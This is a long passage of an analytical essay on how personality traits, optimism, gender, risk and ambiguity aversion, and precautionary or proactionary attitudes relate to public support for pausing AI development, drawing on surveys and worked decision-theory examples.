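Dispositional optimism differs from unrealistic optimism, which is a mistake about one's own chances. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked college students to compare their futures with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to own a home and less likely to develop a drinking problem, which can't be true of the group as a whole. If most workers expected AI to take other people's jobs but not their own, they would be making the same kind of mistake. A dispositional optimist isn't necessarily mistaken,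 since someone with good health and savings may be right to expect a good life.

Optimism about technology is a view of one subject, so a generally gloomy person can still have great faith in vaccines and microchips. It was the best predictor of thinking AI is good for humanity in the 24 countries that Flanders and Nungsari studied. A low p(doom) is a forecast rather than an attitude, and pessimism can produce it. Someone who expects AI research to disappoint will give a low p(doom) because they don't think anyone will build superintelligence.

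It also isn't obvious which plan an optimist would favor. Optimists should expect AI to go well, but also expect a pause to go well, with China agreeing to it, the labs complying, and research picking up again afterward. Pessimism can also support pushing ahead, as in wolajacy's warning that a pause would turn into a long slump.

No published study appears to have given the same people the Life Orientation Test and a question about pausing AI. The nearest substitute is a study of positive orientation, which combines optimism, self-esteem and satisfaction with life. *The mediating role of positive orientation* (Talik, 2026) measured this trait, the Big Five and attitudes toward AI in 922 Polish adults in December 2023. People with a more positive orientation liked AI slightly more, with a correlation of 0.15, or about 2 percent of the variance. The correlation for optimism alone could be higher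 or lower.

Talik also tested whether neuroticism affects attitudes toward AI by lowering positive orientation. Each extra point of neuroticism went with 0.35 points less on the attitude scale, which runs from 4 to 40. About half of that difference passed through positive orientation. Talik calls this total mediation because the remaining half, the direct effect, wasn't statistically significant. But the direct effect was as large as the indirect one, and a nonsignificant effect isn't necessarily zero. The two traits also correlate at −0.43, so some of the apparent mediation may arise because both scales partly measure the same negative outlook.

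### Who likes AI

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave 298 Americans a 44-question Big Five test and a 12-question scale of attitudes toward AI. Of the five traits, only agreeableness significantly predicted those attitudes, with a standardized coefficient of 0.29. Together, the five traits explained 8 percentage points more of the variance than age and gender alone.

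A tendency to believe in conspiracies predicted less favorable attitudes (−0.22) and added another 4 points. Stein and colleagues think trust may explain both results, since agreeable people think well of others, perhaps including the people who build AI, while conspiracy-minded people suspect them. If so, both results have more to do with trust than with worry or optimism.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano also found that agreeable people were more favorable about AI's large-scale impact, while lonely people and people high in neuroticism were less favorable. Their 402 US participants rated statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. They were not asked for probabilities of catastrophe, as the paper's title, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, might suggest.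 An anxious person is more likely to agree with almost any statement that begins "I worry", so the wording may have created part of the link with neuroticism.

Neuroticism had similar correlations with liking AI in Stein and colleagues' sample (−0.07) and Talik's (−0.11), although Stein and colleagues found no significant link and the other studies did. The smaller sample had only 298 people, so chance could easily explain the difference between the two correlations. Stein and colleagues' regression coefficient for neuroticism was slightly positive (0.08), probably because the regression adjusts for agreeableness and conscientiousness, which were much lower among people high in neuroticism.

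People high in openness probably like AI a little more, at least in some countries. Openness correlated 0.14 with liking AI in the American sample and 0.06 in the Polish one, and only the American correlation was significant. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025) found that openness mattered more in a British sample and conscientiousness mattered more in an Arab one, and that personality mattered less than expected.

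Findings on agreeableness conflict. It correlated 0.22 with liking AI in Stein and colleagues' sample but −0.03 in Talik's, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Talik's test had only two questions per trait, but even at the lowest reliability reported for its Polish version, the extra noise would only shrink a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.16. Guingrich and Graziano used a test of the same length in the US and still found the link. Agreeableness may be associated with different opinions of AI in Poland, or the link may depend on which questions researchers ask about AI.

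### Who wants strict regulation

In the largest study of personality and AI policy, 47,951 adults in New Zealand were asked between late 2018 and mid-2019 how strongly they supported strict regulation to limit the development and use of AI. This question comes closer to measuring support for a pause than asking whether people like AI would, although someone who only wanted to restrict facial recognition might also have agreed. The researchers measured the Big Five personality traits and a sixth, honesty–humility, which covers modesty and an unwillingness to exploit others.

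The first two columns of numbers below show correlations with liking AI. The last column shows regression coefficients for supporting strict regulation, adjusted for the other traits and demographics.

| Trait | Liking AI, US (Stein and colleagues) | Liking AI, Poland (Talik) | Strict regulation, New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
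| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | −0.11 | 0.02 |

People high in neuroticism wanted slightly more regulation, and people high in openness wanted slightly less. Agreeable people also wanted slightly more regulation, even though agreeable Americans liked AI more. Someone who thinks well of others might trust both the engineers who build AI and the officials who restrict it, or might like AI and still care about the people it could harm.

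All these links are tiny. The six traits together explained 1.6 percent of the variance in support for strict regulation. If you used all six scores to guess which of two randomly chosen New Zealanders was keener on regulation, you would be right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The New Zealand researchers didn't adjust for beliefs about AI, so these figures, unlike worry's 3 points in the invented survey, include any influence personality has through those beliefs. They did adjust for gender, and because women score higher on neuroticism on average, the regression may have attributed some of neuroticism's influence to gender. Noise in people's answers also makes personality appear to explain less than it does. But if only 40 percent of the variance in the answers was real, as is typical for a single question, personality would still explain only about 4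 percent of the real part.

A better reason for caution is that people answered the survey more than three years before ChatGPT came out, and it didn't explain what AI was. Many respondents probably had no settled opinion for their personality to influence. The survey has followed New Zealanders since 2009, so if it covers AI again, researchers could compare the answers with personality scores from long before most people had thought about the subject.

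### Who wants a pause

In April 2023, weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults about the proposal. The question mentioned that some technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. An estimated 51 percent of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and 25 percent opposed it.

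The poll asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, though it didn't measure personality. Those who worried more were more likely to support a pause, as were those who expected more harm from AI and those who thought it more likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

Only 28 percent of people worried a fair amount or more, though, so at least 23 of the 51 percentage points of support for a pause came from people who worried little or not at all. Fear of extinction can't explain most of the support either, because only 22 percent thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely. Many people seem to have supported a pause as an ordinary precaution.

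Worry about AI is also different from a general tendency to worry. A calm person may worry about AI after reading something alarming, while an anxious person may worry mostly about money. The association in this poll is therefore partly between a preference about AI and a reaction to AI, and we can't conclude from it that anxious people want a pause.

In the 2023 US survey reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, perceived risk predicted support much better than personality did in New Zealand. Its coefficients were eight to ten times as large as the largest personality coefficient in New Zealand. The surveys differ in country, year and questions, and the risk measure has an advantage as a predictor because it is about AI. Still, the gap is so wide that the strong claim is very probably false for the Big Five in the general public.

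### The gender gap

Men in the Rethink Priorities poll were about 1.5 times as likely as women to oppose a pause. With 25 percent opposed overall, that implies roughly 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, though supporters outnumbered opponents in both groups. Beliefs about how capable AI will become don't explain the gap, because women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever surpass human intelligence. The six personality traits in the New Zealand study don't explain it either. After the researchers adjusted for them, being a woman still had a coefficient of 0.11 for supporting strict regulation, nearly twice that of any trait.

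Women may instead be more averse to risk in general. A risk-averse person will accept a lower average payoff in return for more certainty. Researchers measure this by offering gambles or by asking people how willing they are to take risks, and the two methods often give different results. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave about 1,500 people dozens of such measures. People described their own risk-taking fairly consistently from one measure to another, but their choices in gambling tasks were only weakly related to those descriptions or to their choices in other tasks.

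General risk aversion has been a poor predictor of opinions about AI. In the large German survey, people's general willingness to take risks was unrelated to how risky they found AI, and risk-averse Americans in 2021 were, if anything, more eager to use it.

*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) studied 543 people from several countries. "Pessimism aversion" is the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's term for the habit of dismissing bleak forecasts because they are unpleasant. Applied to AI, it means an overly rosy view that neglects the dangers. The researchers thought risk-averse people might show less of it, but the two were roughly independent. AI pessimism aversion also overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about whether people viewed AI positively or negatively, so it may mostly measure how much people like AI.

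Beatrice Magistro and colleagues found better evidence for risk aversion in a November 2023 survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians. According to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), the researchers asked people to choose between a sure $1,000 and a 50 percent chance of $2,000. They also asked, on a 0-to-10 scale, whether the risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits. The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* gives the averages as 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men. More women than men took the sure $1,000. Among people who chose the gamble, men and women rated AI about equally risky.

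But among people who took the sure money, women still rated AI as riskier than men did. If the gap existed only because more women are risk-averse, it should have disappeared in both groups. Magistro and colleagues point to exposure as another cause, since women hold many of the clerical jobs that AI could automate. It's also possible that one choice between two payoffs is too crude a measure, and that the women who took the sure money were more risk-averse than the men who did.

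Magistro and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people read about a company adopting generative AI. The chance of a net gain in jobs varied from 30 to 100 percent. When the gain was certain, men and women supported the plan about equally. At 30 percent, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. Magistro concluded that the gap "seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". However, a plan with a 30 percent chance of adding jobs is also a worse plan, so women may have been reacting to the lower chance of success. Comparing a certain gain of 100 jobs with a 50 percent chance of 200 would have tested aversion to uncertainty more directly.

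These results concern companies adopting AI, and a preference for a pause could have other causes. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, the coefficient for being a woman was 0.14 for slowing AI development, or a little under half a point on a seven-point scale. Adjusting for trust in government, in AI companies and in AI itself halved it to 0.07, and adding perceived risk barely changed it (0.06). For bans, the coefficient fell from 0.17 to 0.11 after the adjustment for trust and stayed there after perceived risk was added. Trust seems to explain more of the gap than perceived risk does, but the researchers added trust first, so anything both could explain was attributed to trust. A considerable gap over bans remained after both adjustments, and the survey didn't measure general risk aversion.

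Specific worries may matter more than general caution. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) combined concerns about AI's effects on mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs into one index. Among middle-aged adults, this index was the most important predictor of how often both men and women used generative AI, ahead of digital skills and education. However, the finding concerns use rather than which AI strategy people favor.

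### Why worry may not lead to a pause

One anxious person may fear AI itself, another may fear that China will build superintelligence first, and a third may fear that a government strong enough to enforce a pause would never give up its new powers. All three might score high on neuroticism, but only the first has much reason to support a pause.

Suppose each standard deviation of worry raises support for a pause by 0.3 among the 60 percent of people who mainly fear AI, and lowers it by 0.3 among the 40 percent who mainly fear a rival or the state. The average effect is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. Worry would look nearly irrelevant in a survey, even though it affected every person's preference.

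Some evidence suggests that people's fears about AI differ in this way. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* separates several kinds of anxiety and finds that women were more afraid of a machine revolt (3.10 against 2.95 for men), while men were more anxious about losing jobs to AI (2.95 against 2.83). These differences are small, but they show that a single score for "AI anxiety" can hide opposite patterns.

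This explanation is a little too convenient, since anyone could use it to excuse any weak correlation. None of these studies tested it, which would require asking people what they fear most and then checking whether worry predicts support for a pause among people with one fear and opposition among people with another.

A simpler explanation is that a trait influences a preference through several steps, and its effect weakens at each one. Someone can expect a danger without worrying about it. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that in Menon and Zhang's experiment on automation, reading any of the forecasts made people more aware of the risk, but only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised their worry about losing jobs. People can also fear superintelligence and still like the AI they have. In a survey of 159 Americans, *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward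 Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only −0.30 between attitudes toward AI and fear of the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself.

If a trait affects policy preferences through a series of weak steps, its overall effect will be very weak. Suppose that a one standard deviation increase in neuroticism raises dislike of AI by 0.11 standard deviations, the size of Talik's correlation, and that each standard deviation of dislike raises support for strict regulation by 0.3. Neuroticism would then raise support by about 0.03, close to the 0.02 found in New Zealand. The effect could therefore be this small even if different people's fears don't cancel out.

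## Precautionary and proactionary attitudes to new technology

Big Five questionnaires may predict so little about people's views on AI partly because they cover life in general. Attitudes to new technology could predict more. Under the precautionary principle, an invention must be proven safe before anyone may use it. Other people favor the proactionary principle, which requires proof that an invention is dangerous before anyone may stop it. Both sides of the AI debate use these principles in their arguments.

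### The two principles

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law and has many versions. Governments adopted a weak one in 1992, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or who has to supply it.

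Scientists, officials and activists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. In their statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) reproduces, they called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". The harm doesn't have to be serious. They also held that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

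The philosopher Max More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It grew out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology). He values the freedom to innovate so highly that he puts the burden of proof on "those who propose restrictive measures". He argues that decision makers should count the opportunities lost through a restriction as fully as the harm it prevents, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. In his view, they should consider restrictions only when the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable.

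More's rules have no obvious implication for AI. They put hypothetical threats behind known ones, so cancer would take priority over human extinction. But More also gives priority to irreversible harms and discounts a harm according to how well people could adapt to it, and nobody could adapt to extinction. Someone who accepted all of More's rules and thought extinction fairly likely could therefore support a pause in AI development.

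### Who has to prove what about AI

Pause advocates usually put the burden of proof on developers. The March 2023 open letter said powerful AI should be developed "only once we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. An October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely, as well as strong public support. This goes further than the Wingspread statement, because proof of safety alone wouldn't be enough to end the ban.

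The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the burden of proof on people who warn about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he asked them for a testable hypothesis and what would falsify it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, later that year, he named the precautionary principle as an enemy and called deaths that faster AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The sociologist Steve Fuller takes a milder view in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*. He would make the proactionary principle the general rule and allow precaution as an exception when its supporters can justify it in a specific case.

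Supporters of a lab-led plan can agree with pause advocates about who should bear the burden of proof. Altman and Brockman's proposal, for example, puts it on any lab that wants to pass a limit. A pause advocate might accept that rule but object to letting labs judge the proof or keep building until they reach the limit. So a survey question about the burden of proof would probably identify accelerationists, but it would be less useful for distinguishing pause advocates from supporters of a lab-led plan.

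### How people with the same forecast can choose differently

A decision about a new technology can go wrong by blocking one that would have been safe or by allowing one that turns out to be disastrous. Suppose blocking causes a loss of C, a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and the probability of catastrophe without a block is p. Allowing the technology then has an expected loss of p × L. If blocking removes the danger completely, it is the better choice when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

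Barnett's figures imply a rough threshold for the risk of extinction from AI above which a halt would save lives on balance. If a ten-year halt would lead to a billion deaths and extinction would kill eight billion people, the threshold is 12.5 percent for a halt that removes all the danger and 25 percent for one that removes half.

Suppose Paul and Nadia share every forecast, including a 5 percent chance of extinction that a ten-year halt would remove. They disagree only about how to weigh deaths. Paul counts all deaths equally, so he would support the halt only if the chance of extinction were above 12.5 percent, and he wants development to continue. Nadia thinks a death caused by a technology is four times as bad as a death the technology could have prevented. Her threshold is a quarter of Paul's, or about 3 percent, so she wants the halt.

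But Nadia could also favor the halt without weighing deaths differently from Paul. If she thought that ten years of AI medicine would save only 200 million lives, her threshold would be 2.5 percent, and she and Paul would have a factual disagreement about medicine. A researcher who knew only her p(doom) and her preferred plan couldn't tell whether she had a precautionary attitude or low expectations of AI medicine.

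The burden of proof matters most when nobody can estimate the probability of harm well, because it then sets the default outcome. Suppose the threshold for blocking a technology is 12.5 percent and the evidence is compatible with anything from 1 to 30 percent. Neither side can prove its case, so the technology stays blocked if developers have to show that the probability is below the threshold, and development continues if critics have to show that it is above.

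Comparing expected costs also leaves out risk aversion. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) compares a certain loss of $20 with a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble has a slightly smaller expected loss, $19.80, but Sunstein expects most people to choose the certain loss. People buy insurance for much the same reason. Someone who treats a pause as insurance will want one even when the probability of catastrophe is somewhat below C/L.

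### Delay has victims too

Unlike an insurance premium, a pause could cause deaths as well as cost money. Precautions can create risks of their own, and for this reason Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it "leads in no direction at all". If every possible threat to health requires precaution, the principle forbids both acting and not acting. Strict testing of new drugs protects people from harmful ones but keeps useful ones from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning. A strict limit on arsenic in tap water may make local water systems so expensive that households dig private wells, whose water can contain even more arsenic.

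The same problem arises with AI. A pause could deprive sick people of new treatments or let a less careful developer take the lead. Under the strong principle, supporters of a pause would have to prove that neither will happen, just as developers would have to prove that their models won't kill anyone.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, and they assume that nature is more benign than technology. Vivid dangers, even improbable ones, come to mind more easily than the side effects of regulation. If this is right, a "precautionary" person may be no more cautious than anyone else, and may just be thinking about a different danger.

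One reply, which Sunstein also developed, is to reserve precaution for irreversible or catastrophic harm. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. The principle then no longer forbids everything, because most people wouldn't put a year's delay to a useful drug, though a serious harm, in the same category as extinction.

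Someone who rejects a long pause can still have reason to support a short one, because it keeps open the choice between halting and going ahead. In Paul's view, going ahead means 400 million expected deaths (5 percent of eight billion) and a ten-year halt means a billion, so he would go ahead. Now suppose that a one-year pause leads to 100 million deaths and reveals for certain whether AI would be deadly. If it would be, the world then halts development for ten years, which leads to a billion more deaths. If not, development resumes. The expected number of deaths is 100 million plus 5 percent of a billion, or 150 million. That is well below 400 million, so Paul should want the short pause.

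But if researchers learn nothing during the year and the danger is unchanged when development resumes, the expected loss is 500 million, and Paul should oppose any pause. He should also hesitate if he shares wolajacy's fear that the field would struggle to restart. The case for a short pause therefore depends on what researchers could learn during it and whether development could resume afterward.

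Restricting precaution to irreversible harm also requires saying what counts as irreversible. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backward. A patient's death during a pause is irreversible too. So the reply has to rely on special features of extinction, such as its scale and the fact that nobody would be left to recover.

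Some people also think that both building AI and pausing it could end in catastrophe. They may fear a permanent tyranny set up to enforce the pause, or think that only advanced AI could stop an engineered pandemic. For them, even the restricted principle forbids both options, so they have to go back to comparing probabilities. The reply is much more useful to someone who thinks that only building AI could end in catastrophe, which is itself an empirical belief.

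### Principle, habit and verdict

The word "precautionary" can describe a principle someone argues for, a habit of mind they bring to every technology, or their verdict on a single technology. Wanting AI paused doesn't necessarily mean that someone is wary of technology in general, because many combinations of verdicts that look inconsistent can easily follow from a single rule.

Someone might favor nuclear power and gene editing but want AI paused. Suppose she thinks that blocking a nuclear program would cause 100,000 deaths through extra coal pollution, and that the accident it might prevent would kill 200,000 people. Her threshold for blocking the program is then a 50 percent chance of an accident, compared with a 12.5 percent chance of disaster for AI. If she put the probability at 15 percent in both cases (far too high for a reactor, but simpler to compare), she would build the reactors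 and pause AI. She could also support gene editing if she expected large medical benefits and thought that doctors could contain any mistakes.

The reverse case is a man who opposes genetically modified food but wants AI developed quickly. He may live in a rich country with plenty to eat, and think that blocking a new crop would cause 100 deaths there but might prevent 10,000. His threshold for blocking the crop is then a 1 percent probability of disaster. If both technologies had a 2 percent probability of disaster, he would block the crop and go ahead with AI. Or he might have no such rule and just dislike the idea of altered food.

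Self-interest could produce the same pattern. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, argue that how much knowledge people demand before acting is likely to depend on how the consequences would affect them. Their example is fossil fuel production, where companies gain from acting quickly and other people worry about their water. An engineer with shares in an AI lab and a clerk whose job the lab's products could replace may want different amounts of proof about AI, even if they would want the same amount about a new pesticide.

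People can also change their minds about AI without any obvious change in temperament. In the 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in online discussions among the Extropians, the movement that produced More's principle, and in 2000 co-founded an institute to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI would be deadly by default, and in 2023 called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Bostrom has moved in roughly the opposite direction. Two well-known thinkers aren't a representative sample, but in both cases a change in reasoning is a more natural explanation than a change in personality.

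### Are people consistent across technologies?

If people have a general precautionary habit, those who are warier than most about one technology should also be warier than most about others. Some evidence supports this, but the links are weak. The National Science Board's *The Relationship between General and Specific Attitudes about S&T* (2018) uses a 2016 US survey that asked whether scientific research does more good or harm, and how dangerous several technologies are. Each extra point of belief in the benefits of science, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.2 points less perceived danger from genetically modified food and from nuclear energy. For water pollution, air pollution and global warming, the difference was less than 0.01 points.

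The links were somewhat stronger for nanotechnology. The National Science Board suggests that people may rely more on general attitudes when a technology is fairly new to them. If so, these attitudes could matter more for people's views of superintelligence than for their views of chatbots.

The survey may also understate the consistency because it used single questions. If answers to two questions are equally spread out, and a one-point difference on one goes with a 0.2-point difference on the other, the correlation has a magnitude of 0.2 and explains 4 percent of the variance. But if each question has a reliability of only 0.4, the underlying correlation would be a substantial 0.5. Even then, the shared attitude might be a high opinion of science, and someone can admire scientists and still want them to prove that their inventions are safe.

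People fear some new technologies more than others. In 2019, Mathew Marques and colleagues asked 1,011 Australians and 754 New Zealanders how comfortable they were with eight technologies, according to PsyPost's *Facets of conspiratorial thinking linked to the rejection of specific scientific innovations*. Their paper, *Associations between conspiracism and the rejection of scientific innovations*, reports broad opposition to genetically modified food and nuclear power, but more acceptance of 5G networks, recycled drinking water and childhood vaccines. Novelty can't fully explain this difference, since 5G was much newer than nuclear power.

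These averages don't rule out a general wariness of new technology, because the people most uneasy about nuclear power could also be the people most uneasy about 5G. But if they are, the reason may be distrust rather than caution. Marques and colleagues found small to moderate associations between conspiracy beliefs and attitudes to these innovations. Someone who distrusts the people behind new technologies could reject several of them while being quite willing to take risks.

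Countries, too, are cautious about some risks and bold about others. Sunstein notes that European governments have been stricter about hormones in beef and genetically modified food, while the US has been stricter about mad cow disease and carcinogens in food additives. This is only indirect evidence about individuals, since farmers' lobbying and past food scares also influence regulation.

No published scale appears to measure a precautionary or proactionary leaning. The closest is probably the GATT scale of general attitudes toward technology. *Attitudes towards technology and their relationship with pro-environmental behaviour* (2024) introduces it, using three Swiss samples of about 550 people each, to study whether optimism about technology makes people see less need to change their own behavior to protect the environment. The techno-skepticism scale that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues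 used is also close. But liking or distrusting technology is different from having a view on who should bear the burden of proof.

A better measure would hold the stakes constant. Researchers could describe several unfamiliar technologies, state the same loss from a disaster and the same loss from blocking for each, and vary the probability of disaster to find the point at which each person would block the technology. If people with low thresholds for a new crop or reactor also had low thresholds for AI, that would be good evidence of a general habit. The researchers could then ask the same people for their p(doom) and preferred AI plan, and test whether the habit or p(doom) better predicted the plan.

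### A replacement for left and right?

In their book *The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller and Veronika Lipińska suggest that these attitudes could replace left and right in politics. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, Fuller describes the left as an uneasy alliance of technocrats and communitarians, and the right as one of libertarians and traditionalists. He expects communitarians and traditionalists to unite around precaution, and technocrats and libertarians around innovation.

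In an essay excerpted in IEET's *The Proactionary Imperative* (2013), Fuller describes precautionary policymakers as trying to prevent the worst outcomes and proactionary ones as trying to promote the best opportunities. He also told the Breakthrough Institute that where precautionary people tend to see irreversible loss, proactionary people think about compensation for damage. Compensation is a reasonable response to a polluted river, but after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Fuller answers that refusing to change in a changing world can also lead to extinction.

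The alliance of Sanders and Bannon against data centers is the kind of coalition Fuller predicted. Ideology had almost no relationship with support for slowing AI in the 2023 US survey, which also fits his prediction, though the parties may simply not have taken sides yet. Since then, Republicans and Democrats have moved apart in how much they trust AI companies, which looks more like the old partisan divide extending to a new issue. Fuller concedes that winning elections with a proactionary program would be much harder than getting elites to agree on one.

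The prediction also depends on people taking the same side on many technologies, and there is little evidence that they do. A voter who wants more nuclear reactors, more gene editing and a halt to AI would not clearly fit either of Fuller's camps.

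## Ambiguity aversion and status quo bias in choosing between a pause and continued development

Paul and Nadia, who disagreed about a ten-year halt, both put the chance of extinction at exactly 5 percent. Many people who follow AI couldn't honestly be that precise. They might say that anything from 5 to 40 percent seems reasonable and that they don't know how to narrow that range. People differ in how they choose when probabilities are this vague, and economists have studied those differences since the 1960s.

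### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns that each hold 100 balls. One has 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also has only red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw the color you bet on. Within either urn, most people don't mind which color they bet on. But most would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, and the same is true of black.

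No set of probabilities is consistent with these choices. If you prefer the known urn when betting on red, you seem to think that red has less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn. If you also prefer the known urn when betting on black, you seem to think the same about black. They can't both be true, because the ball must be red or black. Many people stuck to their choices after Ellsberg pointed this out, including Leonard Savage, who had devised the axioms that these choices violate.

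Betting on the known urn involves risk. The unknown urn adds ambiguity, which Ellsberg thought was high when evidence is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, or when people's expectations differ widely. His examples included the results of research and development. The chance of an AI catastrophe also fits this description well.

Ambiguity aversion means preferring options with known probabilities to options with unknown ones. Someone can be risk-averse without being ambiguity-averse. They might take a sure $1,000 over a coin flip for $2,000, but not care whether they draw from an urn with a known mix of balls or an unknown one. In the experiment by Magistro and colleagues, people read the exact chance that a company's plan would add jobs, so the experiment varied risk but not ambiguity.

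Ambiguity aversion also differs from pessimism. Ellsberg's cautious person "does not actually expect the worst". They sincerely estimate a 50 percent chance of red, but don't trust the estimate enough to bet on it as they would on a fair coin. Similarly, someone could sincerely give a p(doom) of 20 percent and still choose a plan as though it were 35 percent. A researcher who inferred that person's p(doom) from the plan they favored would overestimate it.

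### Worst cases and best cases

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a rule for choosing under ambiguity, which economists call the maxmin rule. Instead of one probability, a person has a set of probabilities that they consider possible. They work out each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions must act as if they follow the maxmin rule. One condition, which they call uncertainty aversion, is that a person who likes two gambles equally must like a mixture of them at least as much. This might appeal to someone betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. If they flip a fair coin to choose the color, they have exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

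The maxmin rule ranks options only by their worst case. A softer version, alpha-maxmin, gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. A person with an α of 1 follows the maxmin rule, and a person with an α of 0 considers only the best case.

Suppose that continuing to develop AI is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, and that a pause is worth a sure 70. For someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is between 5 and 40 percent, the expected value of continuing is between 60 and 95. A person who goes by the midpoint of the probability range, 22.5 percent, values continuing at 77.5 and prefers it to a pause. A person who follows the maxmin rule uses the lowest value, 60, and prefers the pause.

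For anyone in between, continuing is worth 95 − 35α. This equals 70, the value of a pause, when α is about 0.71, so people with a higher α want a pause and people with a lower α want to continue. They can agree on how great the danger is and how uncertain it is, and still want different plans because they differ in ambiguity aversion.

Ambiguity aversion matters here only because the evidence doesn't settle the question. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* sets a stricter standard, calling a choice "objectively rational" only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the range. Neither plan meets that standard here, because the range includes probabilities of catastrophe below 30 percent, where continuing is better, and above 30 percent, where a pause is better. If the range ran from 5 to 25 percent, continuing would be better throughout, and the degree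 of ambiguity aversion, α, would make no difference.

Surveys that ask for a single p(doom) don't record how wide a range of probabilities the respondent has in mind. Suppose two people both say 20 percent and both follow the maxmin rule. One means between 18 and 22 percent, so continuing is worth at least 78 and they want to continue. The other means between 5 and 35 percent, so continuing could be worth as little as 65 and they want a pause. They have the same p(doom) and the same attitude to ambiguity, and differ only in how precisely they think the risk is known.

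### When the pause is the uncertain option

The example so far assumes that a pause would certainly hold, but a government might cheat or a lab might move abroad. Suppose a pause is worth 80 if it holds and 40 if it breaks, and the chance of its breaking is somewhere between 10 and 70 percent. Its expected value is then between 52 and 76. The person who follows the maxmin rule now compares 52 for the pause with 60 for continuing and wants to continue, even though neither their attitude to ambiguity nor their view of the danger has changed.

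With these numbers everyone wants to continue, whatever their α, so ambiguity aversion has only stopped being a reason to pause. It can also be a reason to continue. Imagine someone who thinks the danger of continuing is fairly well understood, at 20 to 30 percent. They think a pause would be worth 90 if it held and 40 if it broke, but have little idea how likely it is to break and put the chance anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. The midpoints now favor a pause and the worst cases favor continuing:

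| Option | Worst case | Midpoint | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing, 5–40% chance of catastrophe | 60 | 77.5 | 95 |
| A pause that is sure to hold | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| A pause worth 80 or 40, 10–70% chance of breaking | 52 | 64 | 76 |
| Continuing, 20–30% chance of catastrophe | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| A pause worth 90 or 40, 0–50% chance of breaking | 65 | 77.5 | 90 |

Knowing that someone is ambiguity-averse doesn't tell you whether they favor a pause or continued development unless you also know which they think is more uncertain. That is an empirical belief, and people who follow AI disagree about it. The two uncertainties are also linked, because if a pause collapses, AI development resumes, perhaps led by less careful developers. Anyone who finds the danger of AI hard to estimate should therefore find a fragile pause hard to evaluate too.

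### How stable the attitude is

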